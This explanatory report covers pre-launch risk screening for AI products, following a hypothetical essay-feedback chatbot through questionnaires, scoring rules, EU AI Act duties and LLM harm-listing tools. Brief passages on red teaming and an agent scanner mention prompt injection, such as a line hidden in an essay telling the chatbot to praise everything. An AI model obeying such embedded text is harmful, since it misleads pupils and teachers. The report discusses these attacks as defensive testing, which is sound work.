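# Pre-launch ethical and safety risk screening for AI products: what early assessment can and cannot catch

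## What is pre-launch risk screening?

Pre-launch risk screening is a quick check that a company runs on a planned product to decide whether it raises ethical or safety concerns and how much further review it needs. For AI products, the check is usually a checklist or questionnaire. Some companies now use software that takes a description of the product and lists possible harms. Either way, some products proceed and others go to people who review them more closely.

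Harm, risk and incident mean different things, though people who work on AI safety often use them interchangeably. A harm is damage to people, groups or society that has occurred or could occur. A risk is a possible harm, judged by how likely and how severe it is. An incident is an event in which an AI system already in use caused harm or nearly did. If a tutoring program tells a child with dyslexia that her spelling shows laziness, that is an incident, and her distress is the harm. While the program was still being planned, the same outcome was a risk, and someone could have roughly estimated its likelihood. Some harms build up gradually, without any single event that counts as an incident, as when thousands of pupils slowly get worse at building an argument because software does it for them.

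### One product, from idea to update

Suppose a small company wants to sell schools a chatbot that gives pupils feedback on their essays. At the idea stage, the product is only a page of text. The team knows its purpose, where it will be used, that its users will be children and that it will handle their writing. The team does not yet know which language model the chatbot will run on, how good the feedback will be or what pupils will do with it.

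A risk screen needs only what is on that page. Reviewers ask whether children will use the product, whether it handles personal data, and whether its output could affect someone's education or job. A couple of "yes" answers would send the essay chatbot to closer review within minutes. The screen can also catch features that later work could not fix. If the plan included a webcam tool to read pupils' emotions while they write, the team would almost certainly have to drop it in Europe. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's main AI law, lists emotion recognition in education institutions among the nine banned practices.

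In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) propose also asking at this stage how well the model must perform for the product to be useful and safe, and how well it can realistically perform. In their example, speech recognition that makes mistakes is still useful for transcribing voicemail but not court proceedings. Similarly, a pupil can ignore poor feedback about a comma in an essay, but a wrong mark for the essay may stay on their record.

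In the design stage the team picks a model and decides how long to keep the essays and whether teachers will see the feedback. That is enough information to write an impact assessment, a longer analysis of whom the system may affect, how it may harm or benefit them, and what the company will do about it. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 38 distinct methods by 2021, which vary widely in topic and format. For the chatbot, an assessor could name pupils who write in a second language, teachers whose workload changes, and classmates who don't use the product but whose unaided essays will be read alongside polished ones. Nobody can yet say whether the feedback is harsher on second-language writers.

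The team can get a rough answer to that from a prototype. They can submit the same argument twice, once in fluent English and once with a learner's typical errors, and compare the responses. They can also look for made-up quotations, or check how the chatbot responds to an essay in which a pupil describes abuse at home. This is a good time to run the screen again, because the team can replace guesses on the original questionnaire with observations. But the test essays probably come from staff, and the model or the instructions the team gives it may change before release.

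Pre-release testing is more demanding and uses a nearly finished product. In red teaming, people try to make the working system fail or misbehave. They might coax the chatbot into writing the whole essay, or hide a line in an essay that instructs it to praise everything. In an audit, someone independent of the team checks the system and its records against a stated standard. For instance, they might check whether the company ran the tests it reported and whether the results support its conclusions. An audit can take place before or after launch, but at the idea stage auditors would have almost nothing to examine.

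After launch, the company can monitor the product by collecting complaints, sampling conversations and tracking incidents. It learns how people use the chatbot only at this stage, and for this product that may matter more than anything in the design documents. According to the European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026), a review of evidence on generative AI in education, the effect on learning depends on how students use the tool. In experiments, the tool is associated with better results when students engage with the output and add to it from their own understanding, but results can get worse when they take the output at face value. The Commission's announcement of the review, *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026), adds that AI can improve performance without improving learning, and that over-reliance could hold back critical thinking.

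A decent screen at the idea stage would list over-reliance as a possible harm. But no one could tell from the plan whether the pupils at a given school will argue with the chatbot or copy from it. According to the review, there may also be effects on education that are "currently not foreseen by anyone", and no questionnaire can list those.

After approval, the company may switch to a newer model or add a button that suggests a mark out of 20. The earlier approval did not cover these changes, so the updated product also needs a check before release.

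### Why screen early, when so little is known?

At the idea stage, the team can drop the suggested mark by changing one sentence in a planning document. After launch, dropping it may mean rewriting software, renegotiating contracts and telling teachers they will lose a feature they rely on. A product is easiest to change when the team knows least about how it will behave and how people will use it, a problem known in technology policy as the Collingridge dilemma.

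Saxena and colleagues argue for early assessment because some AI concepts are flawed before anyone writes code, ethical problems are hard to fix once a model exists, and later repairs sometimes make bias worse. They built their method from 774 AI cases, of which 261 were cases of harm and the rest were industry case studies and widely used applications. They left out deliberate misuse such as deepfake pornography, so the collection offers little help with a pupil who sets out to abuse the chatbot. The researchers also knew which products had ended badly when they looked for causes, while a team with a one-page plan doesn't know how its product will turn out. The cases support the claim that some failures start with the idea itself, but they don't show how often a team would have spotted the flaw in time.

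A decision to stop a product at this stage generally deserves more trust than a decision to pass it. Some plans, such as reading children's emotions by webcam, are a problem however the model turns out. A pass means only that nothing in the description looked wrong, and the people who wrote the description usually want to build the product.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the check as teams learn more. Bogucka and colleagues note that researchers have recommended impact assessments during design, before launch and after launch. The AI practitioners and compliance experts in their study expected to use the template to guide design as well as to document compliance before release.

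### Recall, precision and base rate

A company might screen 100 planned products, 5 of which have serious problems. The screen flags 10 products, including 3 of those 5.

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Passed | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of screened products with serious problems, here 5 in 100, or 5%. Recall is the share of real problems that the screen flags, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Precision is the share of flags that point to real problems, here 3 of 10, or 30%.

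The screen catches three of the five bad products, six times as many as picking ten products at random would catch on average. But seven of the ten reviews go to products that are fine, and two bad products pass the screen. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the screen sorts 91 of the 100 products correctly, while one that never flagged anything would sort 95 correctly and catch no bad products.

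A lower base rate reduces precision even if the screen stays the same. Suppose only 1 product in 100 had a serious problem, and the screen still caught 60% of the bad products and wrongly flagged about 7% of the good ones. Among 1,000 products, it would catch 6 of the 10 bad ones and raise about 73 false alarms, so precision would fall to about 8%. Reviewers who see about twelve false alarms for every real problem can easily stop taking flags seriously.

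On a real screen, the company can calculate precision by following up its ten flags, but to calculate recall it has to find the two bad products that passed by closely examining the other 90. The table also counts a flag as a hit even when the screen raised it for the wrong reason. If the screen flags the essay chatbot over data storage and the real problem turns out to be copying, the company would still record a success.

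### Who asks for screening?

Companies often design their own risk assessments. Microsoft, for example, has an impact assessment template, which Bogucka and colleagues say it developed through discussions with internal collaborators.

Voluntary standards also call for impact assessment. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that organisations assess how AI may benefit or harm individuals, groups, organisations and society. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations that adopt it to assess the consequences of their systems for individuals and societies. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on how to carry out the assessment.

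Governments sometimes require pre-launch risk screening. Canada's federal government has a scored questionnaire for automated decisions, a US privacy order requires Meta to review new products, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess certain risks. The EU's AI Act covers much more of the economy, but most of its assessment duties do not apply yet.

The AI Act attaches those duties mainly to "high-risk" systems. For stand-alone software, the classification depends on the intended purpose as defined by the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. Education is one of eight areas in the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, and the essay chatbot is a borderline case. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), tools that feed into a final grade are high-risk, while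 tools that give feedback as part of ongoing learning are not. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports teachers use when they decide on grades. Keeping a teacher in charge of the final decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

So the button that suggests a mark out of 20 could make the chatbot high-risk if those marks count towards a pupil's final grade. The provider has to determine whether it does before putting the product on the market, but it cannot know in advance whether teachers will rely on feedback without marks for grading anyway.

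*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them, partly because companies lacked technical standards to follow. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one such standard, on quality management, was out, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

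| Duty under the AI Act | Who must meet it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Stay clear of prohibited practices | Providers and deployers (those who use a system in their work) | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the new ban covering non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material |
| Before sale, decide whether a system is high-risk under Annex III and, if so, meet the requirements, including risk management | Providers | 2 December 2027 |
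| Before use, assess the impact of a high-risk Annex III system on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some deployers in credit and insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Providers | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require either of the assessments due in December 2027. A school that used the chatbot for grading, not the company that made it, would have to carry out the rights assessment. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* places this duty in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, one of the sections the EU postponed. The school will be able to reuse relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires for some uses of personal data. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must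 also develop a questionnaire template to simplify the work.

The high-risk rules are less strict for products already on sale. They would apply to a grading chatbot launched in the summer of 2027 only if its maker significantly changed the design after 2 December that year, which gives the maker a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

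## How do checklists and questionnaires sort products by risk?

Most screening forms work in roughly the same way. The product team describes what the product is for, lists the people it may affect, and answers a set of questions about data, decisions and possible harms. Someone then turns the answers into a risk level that determines which safeguards the team must add and who must approve the product.

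The forms differ mainly in how they turn answers into a risk level. On some forms, a single "yes" sends the product to full review. Others give each answer points and add them up. Open templates consist mostly of written answers, and a reader decides how worrying those answers are. Many forms mix these designs.

### Filling in the form

Microsoft's public *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) covers almost the whole procedure. A team working on the essay chatbot would start with a plain description of the product, the places and languages it will cover, and its intended uses. Each intended use specifies who will use the system, for what task, and where, such as "pupils get feedback on draft essays at home" or "teachers consult the feedback when they grade." The team fills in the next part of the form separately for each use, because the same software can be fairly harmless in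 one use and risky in another.

For each use, the team lists stakeholders in a table, with the possible benefits and harms to each. It also ticks boxes for how complex the task is, how closely people will oversee the system and how predictable its surroundings are. Later pages cover known limitations, likely failures, misuse, and uses the team does not support, which could include schools grading with the chatbot.

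At the end, the team lists all the harms in one table, with an initial idea for reducing each. Reviewers sign off before development begins. At a minimum, the manager responsible for the product confirms that the assessment is complete, which is a much weaker requirement than agreeing that the remaining harms are acceptable. The team must update the form at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

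### One "yes" is enough

Microsoft's template also contains three yes/no triggers for what the company calls Sensitive Uses. The team must answer "yes" if use or misuse of the system could:

- affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, including access to education, credit or a job
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights

Microsoft says that under its internal Responsible AI Standard, teams report such systems to its Office of Responsible AI and follow any further requirements from the review.

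The essay chatbot would probably meet the first trigger if it suggested marks. Even if it didn't, it might meet the second, because a pupil who writes about abuse at home could get a damaging reply. Reassuring answers elsewhere on the form do not cancel a "yes". The team can answer these questions from a one-page plan, so triggers suit the idea stage well.

But triggers only catch harms that their writer anticipated. Suppose pupils rely on the chatbot and slowly get worse at building an argument. They still have access to education, and few people would call them injured. A team could honestly answer "no" to all three questions and miss what may be the product's most important harm.

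Broader wording would raise recall but usually lower precision. Microsoft's human rights trigger is already very broad. According to a note beside it, AI can affect "nearly every internationally recognized human right", so a team that took the note literally would flag almost everything it built. A trigger also doesn't rank the products it flags. A spelling app for schools and a system that decides who repeats a year could both be flagged, and reviewers would have to work out which one needs their time.

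### Canada's points system

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scored questionnaire that federal departments must complete before they use software to make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A private company's essay chatbot falls outside the rules, but scoring it anyway shows how the arithmetic works.

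The scoring rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in a version dated October 2025. Answers to 65 risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Another 41 questions, about consultation and safeguards, produce a mitigation score of at most 75. The current score, which determines the level, works like this:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
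- If the mitigation score is 80% or more of its maximum, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%.

The rules give a maximum score for each area but no points for individual answers, so the chatbot's points below are invented. They roughly follow the questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The algorithm score is high because a language model is hard to explain and its workings may be a trade secret. The decision score is low because the list of decision types does not include education, so the team would have to choose "other".

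| Risk area | Maximum | Feedback only | With suggested marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 | 10 |
| System | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Decision | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Impact | 52 | 18 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 28 | 30 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 76 | 90 |

If the chatbot only gives feedback, it scores 76 out of 169, or 45%. If it also suggests marks, the score rises to 90, or 53%. Earning 62 mitigation points would put the team above the 80% threshold of 60 points and reduce that higher score by 15% to 76.5, or 45%.

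The table below shows what the levels mean in practice. The percentages are from the October 2025 scoring rules. The requirements are from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood before a June 2025 amendment, so details may have changed.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert review | Who makes the decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
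| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

At Levels II to IV, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. It must also tell the public in plain language that it uses the system. Starting at Level III, staff need training courses. At Level IV, the courses recur and the department must be able to verify that staff completed them.

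Without the deduction, the chatbot with suggested marks scores 53%. That puts it in Level III, so a teacher would have to make the final decision and a senior official would have to approve the system. The deduction lowers the score to 45%, which is in Level II, where the software could decide alone and the team needs no such approval. The expert review is the same at both levels. With 59 mitigation points the team would get no deduction, so a single point can separate the two outcomes. The deduction never lowers a product by more than one level, because it removes at most 15 percentage points and each level spans about 25.

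The team can earn those mitigation points for measures it only plans to take. Many of the design-phase questions begin "Will you" and change to "Have you" when the department fills in the form again before the system goes into use. A team that hasn't carried out its plans should then lose the points and might move up a level. By then, though, it may have built a product without the human decision-maker that Level III requires.

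### How a sum can hide a serious harm

The impact area includes questions about effects on rights, health, dignity and income, how long those effects last, and whether anyone can reverse them. Its questions are worth up to 52 points, or 31% of the maximum raw score. A system with the worst possible answer to all of them and no points elsewhere would be in Level II. Real systems with effects that bad would almost certainly score points in other areas too, but one very serious answer among many mild ones doesn't raise the total much.

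In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, PSPC, the federal department that handles government pay, scored a prototype AI assistant for staff working through a backlog of pay cases. Using an older version of the questionnaire, it got a raw impact score of 54, with 31 of those points coming from answers about data. Connecting to other IT systems added 4 points, and a "moderate" impact on health and well-being added 2. If the four impact options run from 1 to 4 points, as the department's answers suggest, a "very high" impact on health and well-being would have added 4 points, the same as connecting to other IT systems.

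The moderate health impact was an expected benefit, since the department thought the assistant would reduce stress by taking over repetitive tasks. It still raised the assistant's score, and a reader who saw only the total couldn't tell that a benefit had contributed to it.

The assistant also barely qualified for the deduction. Its mitigation score was 37, and the 80% mark was 36.8, based on the maximum of 46 in the 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The deduction lowered the score from 54 to 46, but the system would have been in Level 2 either way.

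A score near a boundary matters more when the lower level requires very little. In another of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system for managing officers' workload on claims had a raw score of 30 and was assigned to Level 1, so it needed no peer review or public notice.

This score can also understate risk in early screening, because a team that doesn't know the answer to a question is instructed to choose the option with the fewest points. At the idea stage, the essay chatbot's team hasn't picked a model and doesn't know how it will perform for second-language writers. The product would look safer if the team left these questions open than if it investigated them and found a problem. Some questions in the 2025 version have an "unsure" option with a box for an explanation, so a reader can at least see what the team doesn't know. A more cautious rule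 would give unknown answers the highest score until the team finds out.

The score still has advantages, because anyone can see how the total was calculated, departments that give the same answers get the same level, and each level carries fixed duties. A busy reviewer reading a written assessment may be much less consistent. A simple fix would be to keep the sum but automatically place a system in Level III or above if any answer on rights or health is "very high."

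### Open templates depend on who fills them in

On an open form, the team can write down a harm that the form's author never considered. For example, the team could use the stakeholder table in Microsoft's template to record that pupils may stop thinking for themselves, a harm that none of the three triggers clearly covers.

But an empty table offers little help, so some companies add prompts. Microsoft's harms modelling framework groups harms under four headings, which the OECD's *Responsible innovation toolkit* lists as injuries, denial of consequential services, infringement on human rights, and erosion of democratic and societal structures. For the essay chatbot, a team might list distress from a harsh comment, a wrong mark that keeps a pupil out of a course, exposure of private family details, and a generation with less practice in making an argument. The last heading could help a team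 notice the slow harm that the yes/no triggers miss, but it could just as easily lead them to write something about democracy that is too vague to act on.

A completed form from New Zealand shows how much a risk rating depends on the person answering. *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* (Whitman, Atkinson and Garland, 2024) uses Microsoft's template to assess a pilot chatbot that answers the public's questions about government services. It rates the chatbot's task as "moderately complex". The template's example of a complex task, one level higher, is a system that writes prose in response to prompts, as GovGPT does.

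The team also ticked "simple environment" for GovGPT, a chatbot open to anyone in New Zealand. That category is for settings with limited inputs and few surprises, such as the template's example of a controlled research environment, but members of the public can type whatever they like into GovGPT. The team could perhaps have defended its choice because the chatbot draws its answers only from selected government websites, but the form has no space next to the tick box to give a reason.

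The released copy also seems unfinished. The fairness section has a placeholder instead of a list of languages. The row on groups who might lose out on resources or opportunities is blank, although one of the chatbot's suggested questions is about which benefits a business owner can get. An open template only works if a good reviewer is available and has time to ask about problems like these.

### What practitioners want from a form

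Researchers have tried to improve these forms by designing them with the people who use them. Bogucka and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs started from the complaint that existing assessments cover models, algorithms and systems separately, so people have to gather the same information repeatedly. They also noted that development teams often struggle to get started and need guidance throughout.

Researchers developed a report template over several rounds with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. It centres on a specific use of AI and draws its contents from the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO 42001. To test it, the researchers filled it in for an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company and showed the result to 8 practitioners from that company and 5 compliance experts. These readers found that the report contained the information they needed for an impact assessment.

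That is useful because compliance staff will probably set aside a report they can't use. But the readers judged a report that the researchers had already completed, so we can't tell from this test whether an ordinary product team, with a deadline and an empty template, would list the right harms.

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners on a fairness checklist. The practitioners wanted it to fit into their teams' existing work. They also thought it could turn improvised checks into a regular process and support individuals who raise fairness concerns, often on their own initiative. For example, an engineer who thinks the essay chatbot is unfair to second-language writers has a stronger case if the company's checklist includes the question. The researchers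 warned that teams may misuse checklists that don't match their needs, and that a company's culture affects whether a checklist works.

### The team describes its own product

Triggers, scores and open templates all rely on what the product team writes about its own work. If the essay chatbot's team writes that teachers will always check suggested marks, the product will look less risky on any of these forms. That answer may be wrong even if the team sincerely believes it, because they may never have watched a teacher grade 120 essays on a deadline.

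Teams can also game scored forms, because they can see which answers raise the risk score. The older online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* displays the score and level on the same page as the questionnaire. The answers stay on the user's computer, and users may repeat the questions as often as they like. This helps an honest team learn which design choices create risk, but it also lets a team under pressure try softer answers until the level drops. The government would see only the version the department publishes.

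Canada has some protection against this. Departments must publish the final results and be ready to provide documentary evidence for their answers on request. Publication lets outsiders compare the answers with the system, as anyone can now do with the pay assistant. The New Zealand form, by contrast, became public under the country's freedom of information law with the entire list of stakeholders, benefits and harms removed, for the stated reason of protecting "free and frank opinions". Officials may well write more openly when they expect privacy, but then outsiders can't tell which harms they missed.

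Another approach is to make a senior person responsible for the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that an assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming that a system complies with the directive. The June 2025 amendments strengthened senior-level accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Having to sign gives the official a reason to ask hard questions first, but unless someone independent also examines the system, the official will be relying on answers from the team that built it.

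## How does software generate a list of possible harms?

Since 2023, researchers have built several tools that use a large language model, the kind of AI that chatbots run on, to fill in a stakeholder table. The team describes its product, and the tool suggests people the product might affect and ways it might harm them. Most of these tools only make suggestions, so people still have to decide which harms matter and whether the product can proceed.

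The tool puts the product description into a prompt (written instructions for the model), which often includes a few examples of good answers. The model then writes more answers in the same style. Its training text covers schools, chatbots and AI scandals extensively, so many of its suggestions are sensible. But its only information about the product is the description, with no data from actual use.

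### Farsight: from a prompt to a tree of harms

Many developers now build an AI application mainly by writing a prompt. The essay chatbot's prompt might begin, "You are a friendly writing tutor. Give feedback on this essay." *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that shows warnings inside the software where developers write prompts, so they see them without opening a form. Before designing it, the researchers interviewed ten prompt writers at Google. The six without expertise in responsible AI did not usually think about harms while writing prompts.

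Each time the developer runs the prompt, Farsight compares it with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI incidents. To do this, it turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like an arrow pointing in some direction. Texts with similar content get arrows that point in similar directions. The standard measure of similarity between two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

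similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Farsight uses two cut-offs, 0.69 and 0.75, to label each report irrelevant, remotely relevant or moderately relevant. The researchers chose the cut-offs after an experiment with 1,000 random prompts.

A symbol above the prompt shows how many reports are relevant, and it becomes more eye-catching at higher alert levels. Clicking it opens a sidebar with headlines from up to 30 of the most relevant reports. In the sidebar, the language model also lists possible uses of the product, with one possible harm for each, and sorts the uses into intended, high-stakes and misuse.

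From there the developer can open the full tree. Farsight shows the developer a summary of the prompt to correct. The model then generates uses, stakeholders for each use, and harms for each stakeholder, adding a layer with each click. The developer can edit or delete any box, or have the model rewrite everything below it. If the essay chatbot's team changed "pupils" to "nine-year-olds who are learning English", the harms on that branch should become more specific. The developer can also rate the severity of each harm and export the tree.

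### The essay chatbot in Farsight

The researchers illustrate Farsight with an app much like the essay chatbot. Rosa, a fictional English teacher with too many essays to grade, writes a prompt for an app that gives feedback on them.

| Possible harm | Where it comes from | Rosa's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Students use AI to cheat | News reports in the sidebar | Related to education, but not about teachers using AI to grade |
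| Students feel that the feedback isn't personal | The language model | Hadn't thought of it, and rates it very severe |
| Checking the AI's feedback takes longer than grading | Rosa, prompted by an empty box that reads "increased labor?" | Adds it to the tree |
| Teachers lose their jobs | The language model | Finds it irrelevant and deletes it |

The essay chatbot's team would probably think of cheating without software. Software is more useful for finding harms they might miss, such as the loss of personal feedback. A teacher may remember that a pupil struggled with paragraphs last term and praise her for fixing them, which a chatbot that receives one essay at a time can't do. The team could let teachers add their own comments, or it could store each pupil's earlier essays, though storing them would create a new privacy risk.

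The irrelevant suggestion is job losses, at least at Rosa's school, because she is the only English teacher there and can't keep up. But a company that advertised the chatbot as a way to employ fewer teachers could delete the same box just as easily.

Rosa eventually abandons the app because its possible harms outweigh the convenience. The researchers wrote that ending, so it doesn't show that real teams would stop.

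### Finding the right past incident

Past incidents are persuasive warnings because the failures really happened, but searching for them by similar wording is crude. When people tried Farsight on a maths tutor, it showed them articles about chatbots making things up, and some found these too generic.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) gives an example involving Selzy, an email marketing tool. Text similarity matched Selzy to an incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge. The paper's own tool, also called RiskLens, matched it to one in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, which is much closer to how someone might misuse Selzy.

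RiskLens compares features as well as wording. OpenAI's GPT-4o classifies every product and incident by eight features, such as the technology, the field and the intended users. Each match adds a fixed amount to the incident's score, which a formula converts to a number between 0 and 1. Using the same technology adds 1.18 and being in the same field adds 1.06, while text similarity adds at most 0.50. For the essay chatbot, an incident involving a language model in education would therefore get 2.24 points from those two matches. Even so, removing text similarity nearly doubled the ranking model's error.

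In a blind comparison, GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's choice to the text-similarity choice in 212 of 246 pairs. GPT-4o had also written the relevance ratings that RiskLens learned from, so the result partly shows that RiskLens had learned GPT-4o's preferences. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%, which is some reassurance but not an independent test.

Even a closely matching incident may not apply if the new product has a safeguard that the old one lacked. One person who tried RiskLens pointed out that an incident about missing consent has little relevance to a company that already obtains it. The researchers later added 13 features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. They acknowledge that recording a safeguard doesn't show whether it would prevent a particular failure.

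*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches model cards as well as the AI Incident Database. Model cards are short public documents in which developers describe a model's uses, limits and risks. The tool starts from a description of the underlying model, because tools such as Farsight don't distinguish between two image generators even if only one was trained on explicit images. It finds similar models and incidents, and GPT-4o rewrites their risks in a standard format. The tool then links the risks to likely uses, suggests safeguards and ranks the risks by priority.

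But only 64,116 of the about 461,000 model cards that the researchers collected had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. That left 2,672 cards to search. The essay chatbot's team also couldn't get model-specific warnings until it had chosen a model.

### Other ways to start the list

AHA!, a tool from 2023, uses short scenarios, or vignettes, to describe possible harms with the help of language models or crowds of online workers (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Model Risk Catalog*). For the essay chatbot, a vignette might read, "The chatbot marks down a pupil who writes in her second language. As a result, she..." Asking a crowd is useful because different people will finish that sentence differently.

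A newer method, *ECHO* (2025), creates a vignette for every pairing of a stakeholder with a type of AI bias from a list. Ten stakeholders and five biases would produce 50 vignettes. People and language models then answer multiple-choice questions about the harms in each one. Covering every pairing prevents a team from considering bias only for the most obvious users, but the method creates no vignettes for harms that don't come from a listed bias.

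*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) starts with possible uses of a technology. The tool prompts GPT-4 to describe each use in five parts: the field, the purpose, what the AI does, who runs it and whom it affects. In one example, a school tracks attendance by matching students' faces with a database. The prompt includes 46 fields to cover because the model would otherwise list mostly well-known uses. For facial recognition, GPT-4 suggested identifying illegal loggers, a use the researchers hadn't found in their search of three million papers.

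ExploreGen discards uses that the model rates as unlikely. A second prompt, which includes the text of the EU's AI Act, has the model sort the rest into prohibited, high-risk, and limited or low-risk uses and give a reason for each. The results could warn the essay chatbot's team early about high-risk uses such as final grading. But the legal class is a poor guide to harm, because a chatbot that only gives feedback could be in the lowest class and still leave pupils worse at writing.

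Some tools produce a document that a compliance officer can use. *AI Design* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework that prefills impact assessment reports. Different team members can work on a report in parallel, according to *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026). A prefilled report saves typing and gives the team something to correct, but it can look finished when nobody has checked it. In New Zealand's GovGPT form, the blank row at least showed readers that nobody had answered the question.

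Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRIVY*, adapted Farsight's approach to privacy. Their tool, Privy, takes a product team through these steps:

1. Describe the product idea.
2. List intended and unintended uses.
3. Work out what the AI must be able to do and what data it needs.
4. Go through a taxonomy of AI privacy risks. For each relevant risk, explain how it could arise and whom it could affect, and rate its severity.
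5. Plan how to reduce the risks.

The third step is the most distinctive. One person who tried an early version on a customer service product realised that the product's features depended on sensitive user data. The essay chatbot's team might discover something similar if it planned to store old essays, since pupils write about illness, religion and their families.

Privy has a version with suggestions from a language model and a plain template with the same steps, so a team could get the structure without the AI. A fixed taxonomy makes it harder to forget a known type of risk, but a privacy taxonomy won't prompt a team to consider over-reliance.

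### Reading code instead of a description

Longer inputs could give these tools more information, but even RiskLens, from November 2026, starts from a product's name, a description, and lists of its technologies and purposes.

*Agent Audit* (2026) presents an open-source scanner for AI agents, programs in which a language model can operate other software. The scanner examines the agent's code and the configuration files that connect the model to outside tools, so it can find problems that developers left out of their description because they didn't know about them. It can run automatically whenever a new version is built.

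*Agent Audit*, however, covers only security risks. If the essay chatbot were an agent, such a scan might show that text hidden in an essay could trigger an action the team never intended. The scan would not show whether pupils copy the chatbot's sentences, and at the idea stage there is no code to scan. A full design document would be available before the code and contain far more detail than a short prompt, but it would still be the team's description of its own product.

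### Why a convincing list can mislead

If the essay chatbot's prompt doesn't mention that the pupils are nine years old, or that teachers will see suggested marks, the model has to guess. Farsight lets the developer correct its summary, but that helps only if the developer notices the omission and wants to fix it.

Past incidents also bias the list towards familiar harms. Rao and colleagues explain in their catalog that contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and volunteer editors review them and group them by incident. The collection therefore depends heavily on what journalists cover, and they are much more likely to report on a pupil caught cheating with AI than on a slow loss of skill.

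News coverage can distort Farsight's alert too. In March 2024 the database held 3,412 reports on 649 incidents, or about five reports per incident. Because Farsight compares the prompt with individual reports, one widely covered scandal could count several times toward the alert. A dangerous product might raise no alert if it is unlike anything in the news.

A fluent description of a harm also doesn't mean the harm is likely. Farsight sometimes suggested that scammers would use the maths tutor to explain complex investment schemes to victims. That reads as smoothly as a warning about wrong answers, which are surely a more common problem. RiskLens displays a likelihood rating that users can adjust, but the rating can't be based on usage data when the product doesn't exist yet. RiskRAG gives higher priority to risks that apply to more uses, but a language model generated those uses.

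People also struggle to judge likelihood. Wang and colleagues asked three raters how likely it was that a faulty article summary would damage a journalist's reputation. On a scale of 1 to 4, they answered 1, 3 and 4. A team should therefore treat each generated harm as something to investigate.

Every suggestion also takes time to read. One tree in the Farsight paper has 5 uses, 15 stakeholders and 17 harms. If it had three harms for every stakeholder, there would be 45, and considering each for five minutes would take 3.75 hours. A company with 100 planned products would need 375 hours. The researchers warn of alarm fatigue, which happens in hospitals when most alarms require no action and staff start to ignore them. One person who tried Farsight worried that people have a limited "empathy quota" and that warnings without solutions might use it up.

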